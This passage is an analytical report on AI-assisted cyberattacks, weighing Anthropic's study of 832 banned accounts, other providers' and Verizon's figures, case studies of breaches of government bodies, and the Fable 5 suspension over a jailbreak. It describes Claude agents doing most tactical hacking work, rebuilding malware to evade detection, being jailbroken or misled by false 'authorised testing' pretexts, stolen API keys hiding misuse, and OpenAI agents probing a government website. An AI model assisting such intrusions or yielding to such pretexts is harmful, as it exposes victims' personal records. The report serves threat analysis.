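*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned more than 832 accounts for such activity that year, and the researchers chose those with enough detail to reconstruct what the user was doing.

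The researchers summarised each account's activity, identified the techniques used, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, which roughly follow the stages of an attack from reconnaissance to final damage. The researchers recorded 13,873 actions across all 14 tactics, or about 17 per account. The median account used 16 different techniques, so an "action" seems to mean one account using one technique, however many times it did so.

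| What users sought help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a breached network | 6.5% |

Most users wanted help with preparation. The large share who wanted to collect data may also have been preparing, since someone who asks for a program that steals files would presumably be counted here even if they never reached a victim's machine. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network, the stage at which an intruder on a town council's website looks for residents' records.

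This fits the argument that the later stages of an attack hold people back, but the 6.5% figure has other possible explanations. Some attackers may have used ordinary tools or a different model at that stage. Others may have been banned before they reached it, and Anthropic's record of a user ends with the ban.

Skill made little difference to how many techniques people used. The least skilled users averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The company concludes that AI can now carry out advanced steps for less sophisticated people. The figures support the weaker conclusion that these people now ask AI for help with those steps. In RAND's trial, novices could ask a chatbot about every stage, but nearly all failed the harder challenges.

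### What the risk score measures

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three components: the threat the user appears to pose, how much the model contributed to the harm the user asked for, and the actual or potential impact.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their components, so the risk is zero if any component is zero. The researchers added the components instead because they wanted to identify cases that deserve attention, even when a component is missing. Their example is a user with obvious criminal intent who builds working malware but has no known victim. Multiplying would give this user a score of zero, even though a security team would want to know about them.

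Suppose a user scores 0.9 out of 1 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. Multiplying these scores gives 0, while adding them with equal weights gives 60 out of 100, well above the average of 46.8 for accounts in the study. The chance that an attack succeeds behaves like the multiplied score, because failure at any one stage ends the attack. A high added score therefore means that a case is worrying, but Guru and colleagues say it does not predict success.

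The 54 accounts that used AI to move through networks had an average risk score of 56.4, and no other technique distinguished high-risk users so clearly. This is probably partly because the scoring gives techniques of this kind the most weight. To check whether their rating of users' technical skill was driving the results, the researchers removed it from the score, and the six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order.

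The number of techniques an account used poorly predicted its risk score. The state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, though several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign stood out because the attackers had built scaffolding that let Claude link the stages of the attack with little human help.

### Why the share of riskier accounts rose

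The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second. This rise of 22.6 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference would be around 7 points if about half the accounts fell in each period.

The accounts in the sample therefore became riskier, but this doesn't prove that attackers in general did. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. For detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic's likelihood of catching and documenting a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, would have had to grow to about two and a half times its earlier level in half a year. That would be a big change, but not an impossible one.

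The way the researchers chose accounts could also have contributed. An agent that works for hours leaves a fuller record than a short chat, so accounts that ran agents were probably more likely to have enough detail for the study. Four-fifths of the accounts misused Claude Code. If its use grew during the year, the sample would have shifted towards longer and more serious operations even if the same criminals were running them.

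Claude also improved over the period. Because the score includes the model's contribution, the same request could score higher with a better model. In that case, the danger did grow, even if attackers behaved no differently.

The best evidence that behaviour changed is the kind of help people sought. Use of AI to find valid accounts inside a breached system rose by 8.9%, and its use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Its use to develop tools fell by 12%, and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic presents this as a move towards the later stages of an attack. The longer analysis calls the shift "subtle" and describes the overall pattern as stable across the year, with heavy use in the early stages of an attack and light use in the later ones. Behaviour probably did change, but by less than the jump from 33% to 56% suggests.

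Guru and colleagues also state that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but percentages of a selected sample can't establish it. They also don't say how many of the 832 users had jailbroken Claude, rather than asking for things its safeguards allowed at the time.

### Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

Google's reports have described attackers' use of AI in stronger terms with each edition. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers becoming more productive at research, deception and writing malware, and the May edition described use on an "industrial scale". In September, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, went further, though with a working assumption rather than a count, as the title of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* indicates.

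The latest edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for November, reports that attacks by agents have crossed a significant threshold. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that Google found a system that studies software updates, works out which flaws they fix, and attacks computers that have not yet installed them. Its operator seemed especially interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The system's server held data stolen from victims, but Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked.

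"Autonomous" also has a fairly weak meaning here. Mancini (2026), in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, explains that at the stage Google says attackers have reached, AI carries out several parts of an attack, but at least one human operator is still involved. AI developers reserve their highest risk level for systems that need no human operator. Google sells AI-based defences and promoted them alongside the findings.

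Microsoft (2026), summarising its latest *Digital Defense Report*, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, reports that AI-run attacks remain low in volume and that people still meaningfully direct most complex intrusions. It dates the first increasingly complex autonomous attacks in the real world to July 2026. This is broadly consistent with Google's announcement that a new kind of attack exists, because Microsoft estimated how common such attacks were, mostly over an earlier period.

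Jailbreaks made up 16% of the attack activity Microsoft observed against AI systems running on Azure, its cloud service. These were attempts to manipulate other organisations' AI systems, so the figure doesn't measure how many website break-ins began with someone jailbreaking a chatbot.

OpenAI publishes case studies, which show how attackers work but not how many there are. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers were adding AI to their existing routines. The February 2026 edition adds that attackers combine AI with traditional tools and sometimes use different models for different parts of an operation. *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October, covers political influence campaigns and adds no new evidence on hacking.

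A provider's count can miss part of an attack if the attacker uses several companies' models. For example, if an attacker writes malware with Claude and then uses another company's model inside the victim's network, Anthropic will record only the preparation. Some of the 832 accounts may have belonged to people who did this.

The providers agree that AI mostly speeds up familiar methods. Hultquist said in November that attackers were still mostly targeting known, unpatched flaws, but faster and on a larger scale. Microsoft likewise says AI reduces the effort needed to use existing ways into systems. One exception appears in Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, which announced the first case in which the company believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have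 prevented that.

### Breaches and exploited flaws

Verizon, the American telecoms company, has published a yearly count of data breaches for 19 years, using its own records and those of security firms and law enforcement. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches in the latest count began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* gives the previous year's figure as 20%. The latest count is the first in which exploited flaws were a more common way in than stolen passwords.

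Verizon's 31% covers every breach that began with an exploited flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. Some readers took it as a measure of AI's role. The headline of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), from Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, ThaiCERT, attributes 31% of recent breaches to AI-assisted attacks.

The dates make it unlikely that AI agents caused most of the rise. The incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). In March 2025, Google DeepMind found in tests that exploitation was an experimental Gemini model's weakest skill, and no model completed AISI's simulated company network until April 2026. Verizon notes that its data predate the latest advances. Attackers could still have used chatbots to adapt published exploits more quickly, and Verizon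 says AI is helping to cut the time they need from months to hours.

Slower repairs are another likely cause. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time organisations took to fix flaws had risen from 32 days. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* gives the new figure as 43 days, although it calls this a mean, and adds that the median organisation had about 50% more critical flaws to fix. Attackers would have found more unfixed flaws even if their methods had not changed.

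Verizon's breach data do not depend on AI companies, but its data on attackers' use of AI partly do. Anthropic supplied Verizon with 11 months of the records behind Anthropic's 832-account study. TeckNexus' *Verizon’s 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives an average of 15 AI-assisted techniques per attacker. This is close to Anthropic's median of 16, but both figures probably come from the same accounts, so the similarity is not independent confirmation.

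The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Microsoft reports that CISA added more than 110 between November 2025 and May 2026, most of them within a week of disclosure. That is about 16 a month, but without the figure for an equal period a year earlier, it isn't clear whether the rate has risen. Defenders have little time to respond. An organisation that takes 43 days to install a fix would be exposed to most of these flaws for at least five weeks after attacks began.

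Attackers were getting faster at exploiting flaws long before AI could help them, though AI may be continuing the trend. Figures collected by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber show that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 in 2021 and about 6 in 2023. Nearly 90% of the drop came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Resilient Cyber also reports that 67% of the flaws attackers exploited this year were first used on or before the day of disclosure, up from 16% in 2018. This is compatible with Hultquist's remark that attackers mostly use known flaws, because the 67% counts each flaw once, by its first use, while Hultquist was talking about attacks. For example, a spy agency might secretly use a new flaw against three targets, and criminals might use it against thousands more after the disclosure.

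AI can now speed up that second phase. Resilient Cyber describes a demonstration in which a system of five agents exploited 174 of 178 flaws that attackers were already known to have used, all published after the underlying models' training data ended. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which anyone could pay to use. This test of ability makes the claims about AI-assisted speed plausible for 2026, but it does not show how many criminals have such a system.

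### What criminal forums add

Forum posts provide evidence about criminals that does not depend on AI companies' records. In the forum study by Hughes and colleagues, novices struggled to find jailbreaks that kept working and got little from them.

Google's February report describes underground services that secretly rely on jailbroken commercial models. Buyers do not have to find a jailbreak or replace it when it stops working, which removes the problem that Hughes and colleagues' novices complained about. However, the services may not work well, since swindles are common in criminal markets.

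These services also make jailbreaks harder to count. When a provider bans the account behind a service, it records one offender, though the service may have had hundreds of customers. Customers may not know they are using a jailbroken commercial model, in which case they would not mention it on a forum.

### Whether attacks on websites and public services have risen

Both Microsoft's and Verizon's figures suggest that break-ins through internet-facing systems have become more common relative to other kinds. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports that attackers got in through a public-facing application in 24% of incidents in the 2026 reporting year, up from 15% the year before. Such applications include websites, online booking systems and the portals staff use to log in from home.

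However, these figures are shares, and a share can rise because the total number of incidents fell. If total incidents had dropped by 38%, the share involving break-ins through public-facing applications would have risen from 15% to 24% without any increase in their number. A drop that large seems unlikely, so these attacks probably did increase, but neither company's percentages prove it. The percentages also leave out attacks that flood a website with traffic without breaking in.

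Government was the most targeted sector, with 27% of the attacks Microsoft recorded. Coker gives no figure for the previous year, so it is unclear whether that share has risen. The category presumably includes both foreign ministries, which interest spies, and town councils, which mostly interest extortionists.

Microsoft says that attackers' use of AI to find flaws is "likely" linked to the rise in attacks on public-facing applications. It makes a similar suggestion about phishing, which rose from 7% to 23% of incidents. The phishing claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's records, in which AI-assisted phishing fell. Attackers may have moved this work to cheaper models, since writing a persuasive email no longer requires a good one, or phishing may have risen for other reasons.

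To trace an attack to a jailbreak, someone would have to establish that the attack succeeded, that a model contributed something important, and that the model's safeguards would normally have blocked that contribution. Different organisations hold this information. If an intruder broke into the town council's server, investigators might find a malicious program there, but they could rarely tell which model wrote it, if any did. The model's developer might have a record of someone asking for the program, but not of where that person ran it.

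Google is unusually well placed to connect AI use to real attacks because it runs the Gemini models and investigates break-ins through its subsidiary Mandiant. Even so, some of the clearest cases come to light because attackers are careless. For example, Google learned about the system aimed at French websites from a server its operator had left exposed.

AI has probably contributed to the recent rise in attacks that exploit flaws, and probably contributed more in 2026 than in the period Verizon covered. The size of its contribution is unknown. The aggregate figures provide no estimate of how much jailbreaks contributed.

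### Outages without an attacker

Counting outages would not give a better measure of attacks, because public services also fail without being attacked. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide and disrupted airlines and hospitals.

Microsoft recommends faster patching to defend against AI-assisted attacks, but this leaves less time to test each update and so could cause more failures of this kind. Residents who cannot reach their council's website have no way to tell whether a break-in or a bad update caused the outage.

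### What the counts leave out

Each source misses a different part of the problem.

| Source | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's banned accounts | Misuse that Anthropic detected and could describe in detail | Misuse of other models, and usually what happened to the victim |
| Google's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's reports | Cases and data from each company's own products and investigations | Attacks on victims, or with models, that the company does not serve |
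| Verizon's report | Breaches that somebody discovered and shared | Undiscovered breaches, and in most cases whether the attacker used AI |
| CISA's list | Flaws that attackers are known to have used | How many times attackers used each flaw |
| Forum studies | What people post | Private groups, and successful criminals who keep quiet |

The largest gap in the providers' records is the use of open-weight models, because no company receives a copy of those conversations. The gap mattered less when these models were poor at hacking. The best of them now matches Anthropic's June model on some of AISI's networks, so a skilled group has good reason to use one for any work it wants to hide.

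No count of breaches includes undetected attacks. The intrusions by Anthropic's agents showed that victims can miss even basic break-ins. Small public bodies with nobody watching their systems are probably the least likely to discover one, so the counts may be least reliable for the services most relevant to this question.

The gaps also make trends hard to interpret. If Anthropic bans fewer accounts next year, its safeguards may have led attackers to give up crime, or only to stop using Claude. If Verizon counts more breaches, attackers may have become more active, or defenders may have started using AI to find intruders they had previously missed.

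## Documented AI-assisted attacks on websites and public bodies

Attackers have used AI models to break into government agencies and political organisations and steal personal records. In the largest such case, in Mexico, the AI developer and outside investigators agree that the attacker jailbroke a model. Elsewhere, attackers often got help from models by telling a simple lie or making requests that looked ordinary, and some used stolen accounts. A jailbreak can contribute to a serious breach, but no one can tell from these cases how often that happens, because companies chose which ones to publish.

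### Two campaigns from 2025

In mid-2025, Anthropic found a criminal using Claude Code to steal organisations' data and demand money for keeping it private. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) estimates that the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services.

The criminal supplied the goal, some preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude searched for vulnerable organisations, helped break into them and sorted the stolen files. It then used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin.

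Claude therefore helped with both the break-in and the last of Herley's obstacles, turning access into money. But Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid, so it is unclear whether the criminal earned anything from this help. The criminal copied files instead of locking them, so the emergency services could presumably keep working.

Anthropic detected a more ambitious campaign that September. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

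Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets, approved each move from exploring a system to attacking it, and decided what data to keep. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

These figures leave out the work people did to build the system that let Claude operate this way. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called this work the hardest part. Klein estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without that system.

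The operators also had to check Claude's results, because its output sometimes included logins that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. AISI's results on Zero Energy a year later suggest that the obstacle has become much smaller.

The operators got Claude's help by claiming to work for legitimate security companies and giving it tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's monitoring, but only after some organisations had been breached. The company then spent ten days tracing the campaign and banning accounts.

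### Three operations from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Three are particularly relevant to websites and public bodies.

In spring 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for political reasons, used Claude to target European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14 of them.

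The hacktivist used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw, then compromised at least four websites with it. The flaw was in widely used website software, so the same exploit might have worked on a town council's site. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from a platform that manages political campaigns, some of which revealed people's political opinions. Other stolen data included party donor and membership records, and student applications from minors.

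The hacktivist then built a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people linked to the political movement. Anthropic says one person created the whole platform. The hacktivist wanted to expose people rather than make a profit, so the difficulty of finding a buyer or collecting a ransom did not protect the victims.

A group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Hunan province, targeted about 50 organisations. They took students' personal data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Claude agents searched for flaws and examined possible targets while the operators were away. One line of work produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

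Anthropic identified two of the operators in the flaw-finding operation as undergraduates. The group had other members, and one of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes the operation as the work of two undergraduates, which makes it sound more like a case of amateurs becoming experts than it was.

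Anthropic's account of the group is also slightly unclear. The company says the operators worked hands-on only against victims in China, but the citizen records came from another country. The automated part of the operation may have retrieved them, though Anthropic does not say so.

The third operation was espionage that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. At least one operator spoke Russian. The targets were mostly government, military and diplomatic organisations in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, but the largest reported theft of citizens' data was from a government technology authority in North Africa. The attackers got in with stolen login details and took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies.

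People still chose the targets, while Claude ran commands inside victims' systems and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Claude agents also checked whether security products had recognised the group's malicious software and, if so, rebuilt it. Defenders have traditionally slowed spies down by learning to recognise their tools. Recognising a tool delays spies for less time if an agent can quickly replace it.

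Anthropic says the hacktivist's campaign and the Russian group's would each have required many skilled people a year earlier. This is its investigators' judgement, made without a comparison group like the one RAND used. The claim is more convincing for the lone hacktivist than for the Russian group, since a state espionage service could already employ skilled people. AI probably helped such a service more by increasing the number of targets it could handle at once than by adding new abilities.

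According to the same report, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A supplier like this could serve many small public bodies, and none of them could prevent such a theft by protecting its own website.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unknown attacker stole data from public bodies across Mexico. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the breach when it found the attacker's conversations with Claude exposed online. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit's list of victims includes the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility.

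Gambit initially reported the theft of 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) adds 15.5 million vehicle registrations and puts the number of agencies at nine. Because Mexico has only about 130 million people, many of the taxpayer records are presumably duplicates or belong to companies or people who have died.

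The attacker wanted as many government identities as possible and asked Claude where else to find them. Claude looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Claude had objected at first, but the attacker kept trying until a jailbreak worked, as Anthropic confirmed. Even then, Claude refused some requests.

OpenAI's part in the attack is less clear. The company says its tools refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules, while Gambit says ChatGPT advised on moving through networks and on the risk of detection. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* also found that OpenAI's models had processed data collected from victims. The models may have refused openly malicious requests and accepted ones that looked like ordinary analysis, but that would not fully explain the advice Gambit describes.

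Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial systems, examined more than 350 files from the attack on the water utility, most of them malicious programs written by AI. The attacker had broken into the utility's office network in January. Without any prompting about industrial equipment, Claude identified a server that might lead to the systems that run the water and drainage network. Claude tried to get into that server and failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial systems.

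None of the techniques was new, but Claude built and repaired the attacker's tools in hours, when the same work would traditionally take days or weeks. Claude also supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker did not seem to have. According to the friction argument, attackers should find it difficult to adapt an attack to an unfamiliar target and fix whatever fails, and Claude helped with much the same tasks here.

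The jailbreak probably made the theft larger and faster, but the evidence does not show that it made the theft possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports that, according to Gambit, the attacker got into several of the victim organisations by manual hacking. Someone who could do that might have stolen a good deal of data without the jailbreak.

Some of the alleged victims also dispute Gambit's account. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and Jalisco's state government denied a breach. Gambit had a reason to seek attention, since it published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Anthropic's confirmation is strong evidence that Claude was misused, but it does not establish what the attacker took from each agency.

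### Jailbreaks, pretexts and stolen access

The Mexican operation is the only one of these six main operations in which the developer has confirmed a jailbreak using that word. In both 2025 campaigns, the attackers falsely claimed to be authorised security testers. Such a claim is also a jailbreak, though a very simple one, if the model would otherwise have refused. Anthropic describes no jailbreak in its accounts of the hacktivist, the Hunan group or the Russian group.

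Evidence from outside the AI companies also suggests that simple lies often work. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you’ve got this* examines logs that AI tools left on attackers' machines and reports no sophisticated jailbreaks. Usually, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. When a model with safeguards refused one attacker, that person switched to a model without them, which did the work.

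Hughes and colleagues reached a different conclusion after studying cybercrime forums, where novices complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and soon stopped working. The two studies probably covered different people. Talos studied attackers who had used AI enough to leave substantial records, whereas people who ask for help on a forum are often stuck. Talos also found that skill largely determined what attackers achieved. Beginners could produce malicious tools that worked to some extent, but they could not improve them much.

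A universal jailbreak would be very useful against a heavily guarded model, but most of the documented attackers do not seem to have needed one. They used models that would help with many security tasks if the user gave a plausible reason.

Some attackers also used stolen access to AI models. Customers' software connects to a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer for billing, so a thief with the key can use the model at the customer's expense. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

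A stolen key gets around one safeguard, the developer's knowledge of who is using the model. The attacker's requests appear under a legitimate customer's name and mix with that customer's normal traffic. The model's refusals and classifiers still apply, so a stolen key does not fully replace a jailbreak. If the developer blocks the key, the customer loses access too, and the attacker can switch to another key.

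Stolen access could be more useful to attackers if it came from someone a developer trusts with a less guarded model. Anthropic reports that groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and, in a related campaign, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Every attempt to reach the model failed, and all the keys the criminal stole came from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic itself.

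Criminals who buy access to AI models cannot be sure what they are getting. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to another company's model and stole their Claude login details. This supports the suspicion that underground AI services are often scams, although the stolen logins then gave other attackers real access to Claude.

None of the cyber cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which have weaker cyber safeguards. This is weak evidence that Fable's stricter classifiers work. But Fable had been public for less than three of the nine months the report covers, and the US export-control order took it offline for nearly three weeks of that time. Attackers who could get what they needed from Opus also had little reason to try to get past Fable's classifiers.

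### How many targets the attackers breached

News reports sometimes treat the number of organisations targeted as the number breached. CyberScoop opened its article on the 2025 espionage campaign by saying the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, though Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of break-ins among about 30 targets.

| Operation | Organisations targeted | Reported breaches | How the attacker got the model's help |
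|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | Not given | At least 17 potentially affected | False claim of authorised testing |
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | About 30 | A handful | False claim of authorised testing, tasks that looked harmless |
| Hacktivist, 2026 | 42 | At least 14 | Stolen keys; no jailbreak described |
| Hunan group, 2026 | About 50 | At least 3 | No jailbreak described |
| Russian-speaking group, 2026 | More than 20 | At least 8 | No jailbreak described |
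| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | Not given | 9, of which 2 dispute it | Jailbreak |

The hacktivist got into about 33% of the targets, and the Hunan group into at least 6%. These rates are not a fair comparison of effectiveness, because the Hunan figure counts only the three victims that Anthropic describes and the group may have breached others. The figure of eight for the Russian-speaking group counts organisations that lost email, so it leaves out some other break-ins.

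"Targeted" also has no fixed meaning. Anthropic's count for the Russian-speaking group includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans. The word could cover both ten minutes of research on an organisation and a month-long attack on it.

How successful an attack appears can depend greatly on whether success is measured by the share of targets breached or the number of victims. Talos describes an attacker who used AI to help build a system for stealing login details. The target list contained 9,180 internet hosts, and the recovered files seem to hold data from 54 of them, or about 0.6%.

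The documented harm to public bodies in these operations was mainly data theft. This can be very serious for the people in the records, because they cannot change their date of birth or easily move house. But these cases provide little evidence about AI-assisted attacks that stop a public service from working. The closest was the attempted attack on the Monterrey utility's industrial systems, which failed.

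### Doubts about the companies' reports

Anthropic's 2025 espionage report drew a lot of criticism from security researchers. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that other defenders can look for in their own systems. He also said that the attackers used only standard techniques that existing products could detect. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes a similar complaint about missing evidence.

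Others questioned Anthropic's motives. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card calls the announcement a marketing stunt. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who accused people behind such warnings of wanting "regulatory capture" (rules that favour the companies already in the market). LeCun was not neutral either, since Meta competes with Anthropic.

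Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators of compromise to technology companies and research labs with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to publish them. The company has since published indicators for several operations in its 2026 report. Outsiders can use these to check whether the same attackers have been in their systems, but they cannot verify how much of the work Claude did, because only Anthropic has the full records of the attackers' conversations with it.

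In 2025, Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but noted that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to step in or how reliable the results were. Klein partly answered these questions in the interview by describing the human work. Anthropic has still not published enough for anyone else to test its estimate of 80% to 90%.

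Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the story for another reason. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he refuses to believe that attackers can get models to do things that other users cannot. Later evidence from Talos largely resolves his objection, because the attackers in its logs had no secret method and models often accepted claims that an honest tester could have made just as easily. But those logs come from other attackers, so they do not confirm the details of the espionage campaign.

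Anthropic accepts Beaumont's point that the techniques were familiar, and says the same of the 2026 operations. It argues that the change is in the cost of labour. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) sums this up as "cheaper attacks, not new ones". By Herley's reasoning, attacks become more common as they get cheaper. The cases therefore shouldn't be dismissed for lacking new techniques, although that lack is a good reason to doubt claims of a revolution in hacking.

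The Mexican breach has the best evidence because it comes from four companies. Gambit recovered the attacker's conversations, Dragos examined the tools, and Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had banned accounts. Gambit and Dragos sell security products and benefit from public concern about attacks, but Dragos concluded that current models give attackers no new abilities against industrial systems and criticised the hype about AI shutting down infrastructure.

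### Why notable cases cannot give a rate

Anthropic says that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". It chose the most notable and novel ones, which favours attackers who succeed, such as one who breaks into 14 organisations, over those who soon give up.

An invented example shows how much this selection can distort a success rate. Suppose 1,000 groups use AI to attack 40 organisations each. Ten of the groups break into 13 organisations each, and the other 990 break into none. The overall success rate is 130 out of 40,000, or about 0.3%. A report that describes only the ten successful groups would show a success rate of about 33%, which is 100 times the overall rate.

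The published cases can also make the problem look smaller than it is. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build a private one, and suggested that they might have wanted publicity. Another possibility is that more careful groups use private or open-weight models, and Anthropic sees only the groups that don't. Under either explanation, the known cases would not be representative.

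Victims cannot fill this gap by counting attacks that look automated, because their records may not show whether a model took part, and some attacks by AI agents involve no criminal. For example, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents tried to hack a US government education website.

A useful rate would require developers to report every operation they detect, including failed ones, and to find out what happened to each target. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts covers a much broader range of misuse than its case reports, but it seldom includes what happened to the victims. Even in the Mexican case, where the attacker's conversations are available, investigators have not published a comparison of what the attacker did with the jailbreak and what the attacker could have done alone.

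## The Fable 5 suspension and the attempt to grade jailbreaks by real-world risk

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 went offline for nearly three weeks because the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous a jailbreak was. The government treated it as a national security threat, while Anthropic said it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. They had no agreed way to settle the question, and Anthropic has since proposed a scale that rates jailbreaks by the risk they create.

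### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Two days later, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models to cloud customers, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

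On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave it 90 minutes to do so, without explaining the threat. The export-control order arrived shortly after 5 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the order as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

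The government has said little in public about its reasons. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specifics, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a bypass. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, which had dismissed the bypass as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access. An administration official said that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

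That last remark suggests why a minor bypass could alarm officials. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If researchers could bypass one part of the safeguards within days of the launch, somebody else might bypass a part that blocked something more dangerous. The government seems to have been judging the risk from what else the model could do without its safeguards, while Anthropic was judging only what the bypass had produced.

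The worry had some basis. CNAS reports that, according to Fable 5's model card, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. CNAS does not say how broad a range of requests the jailbreak worked on, and Anthropic maintained in June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

### What the bypass produced

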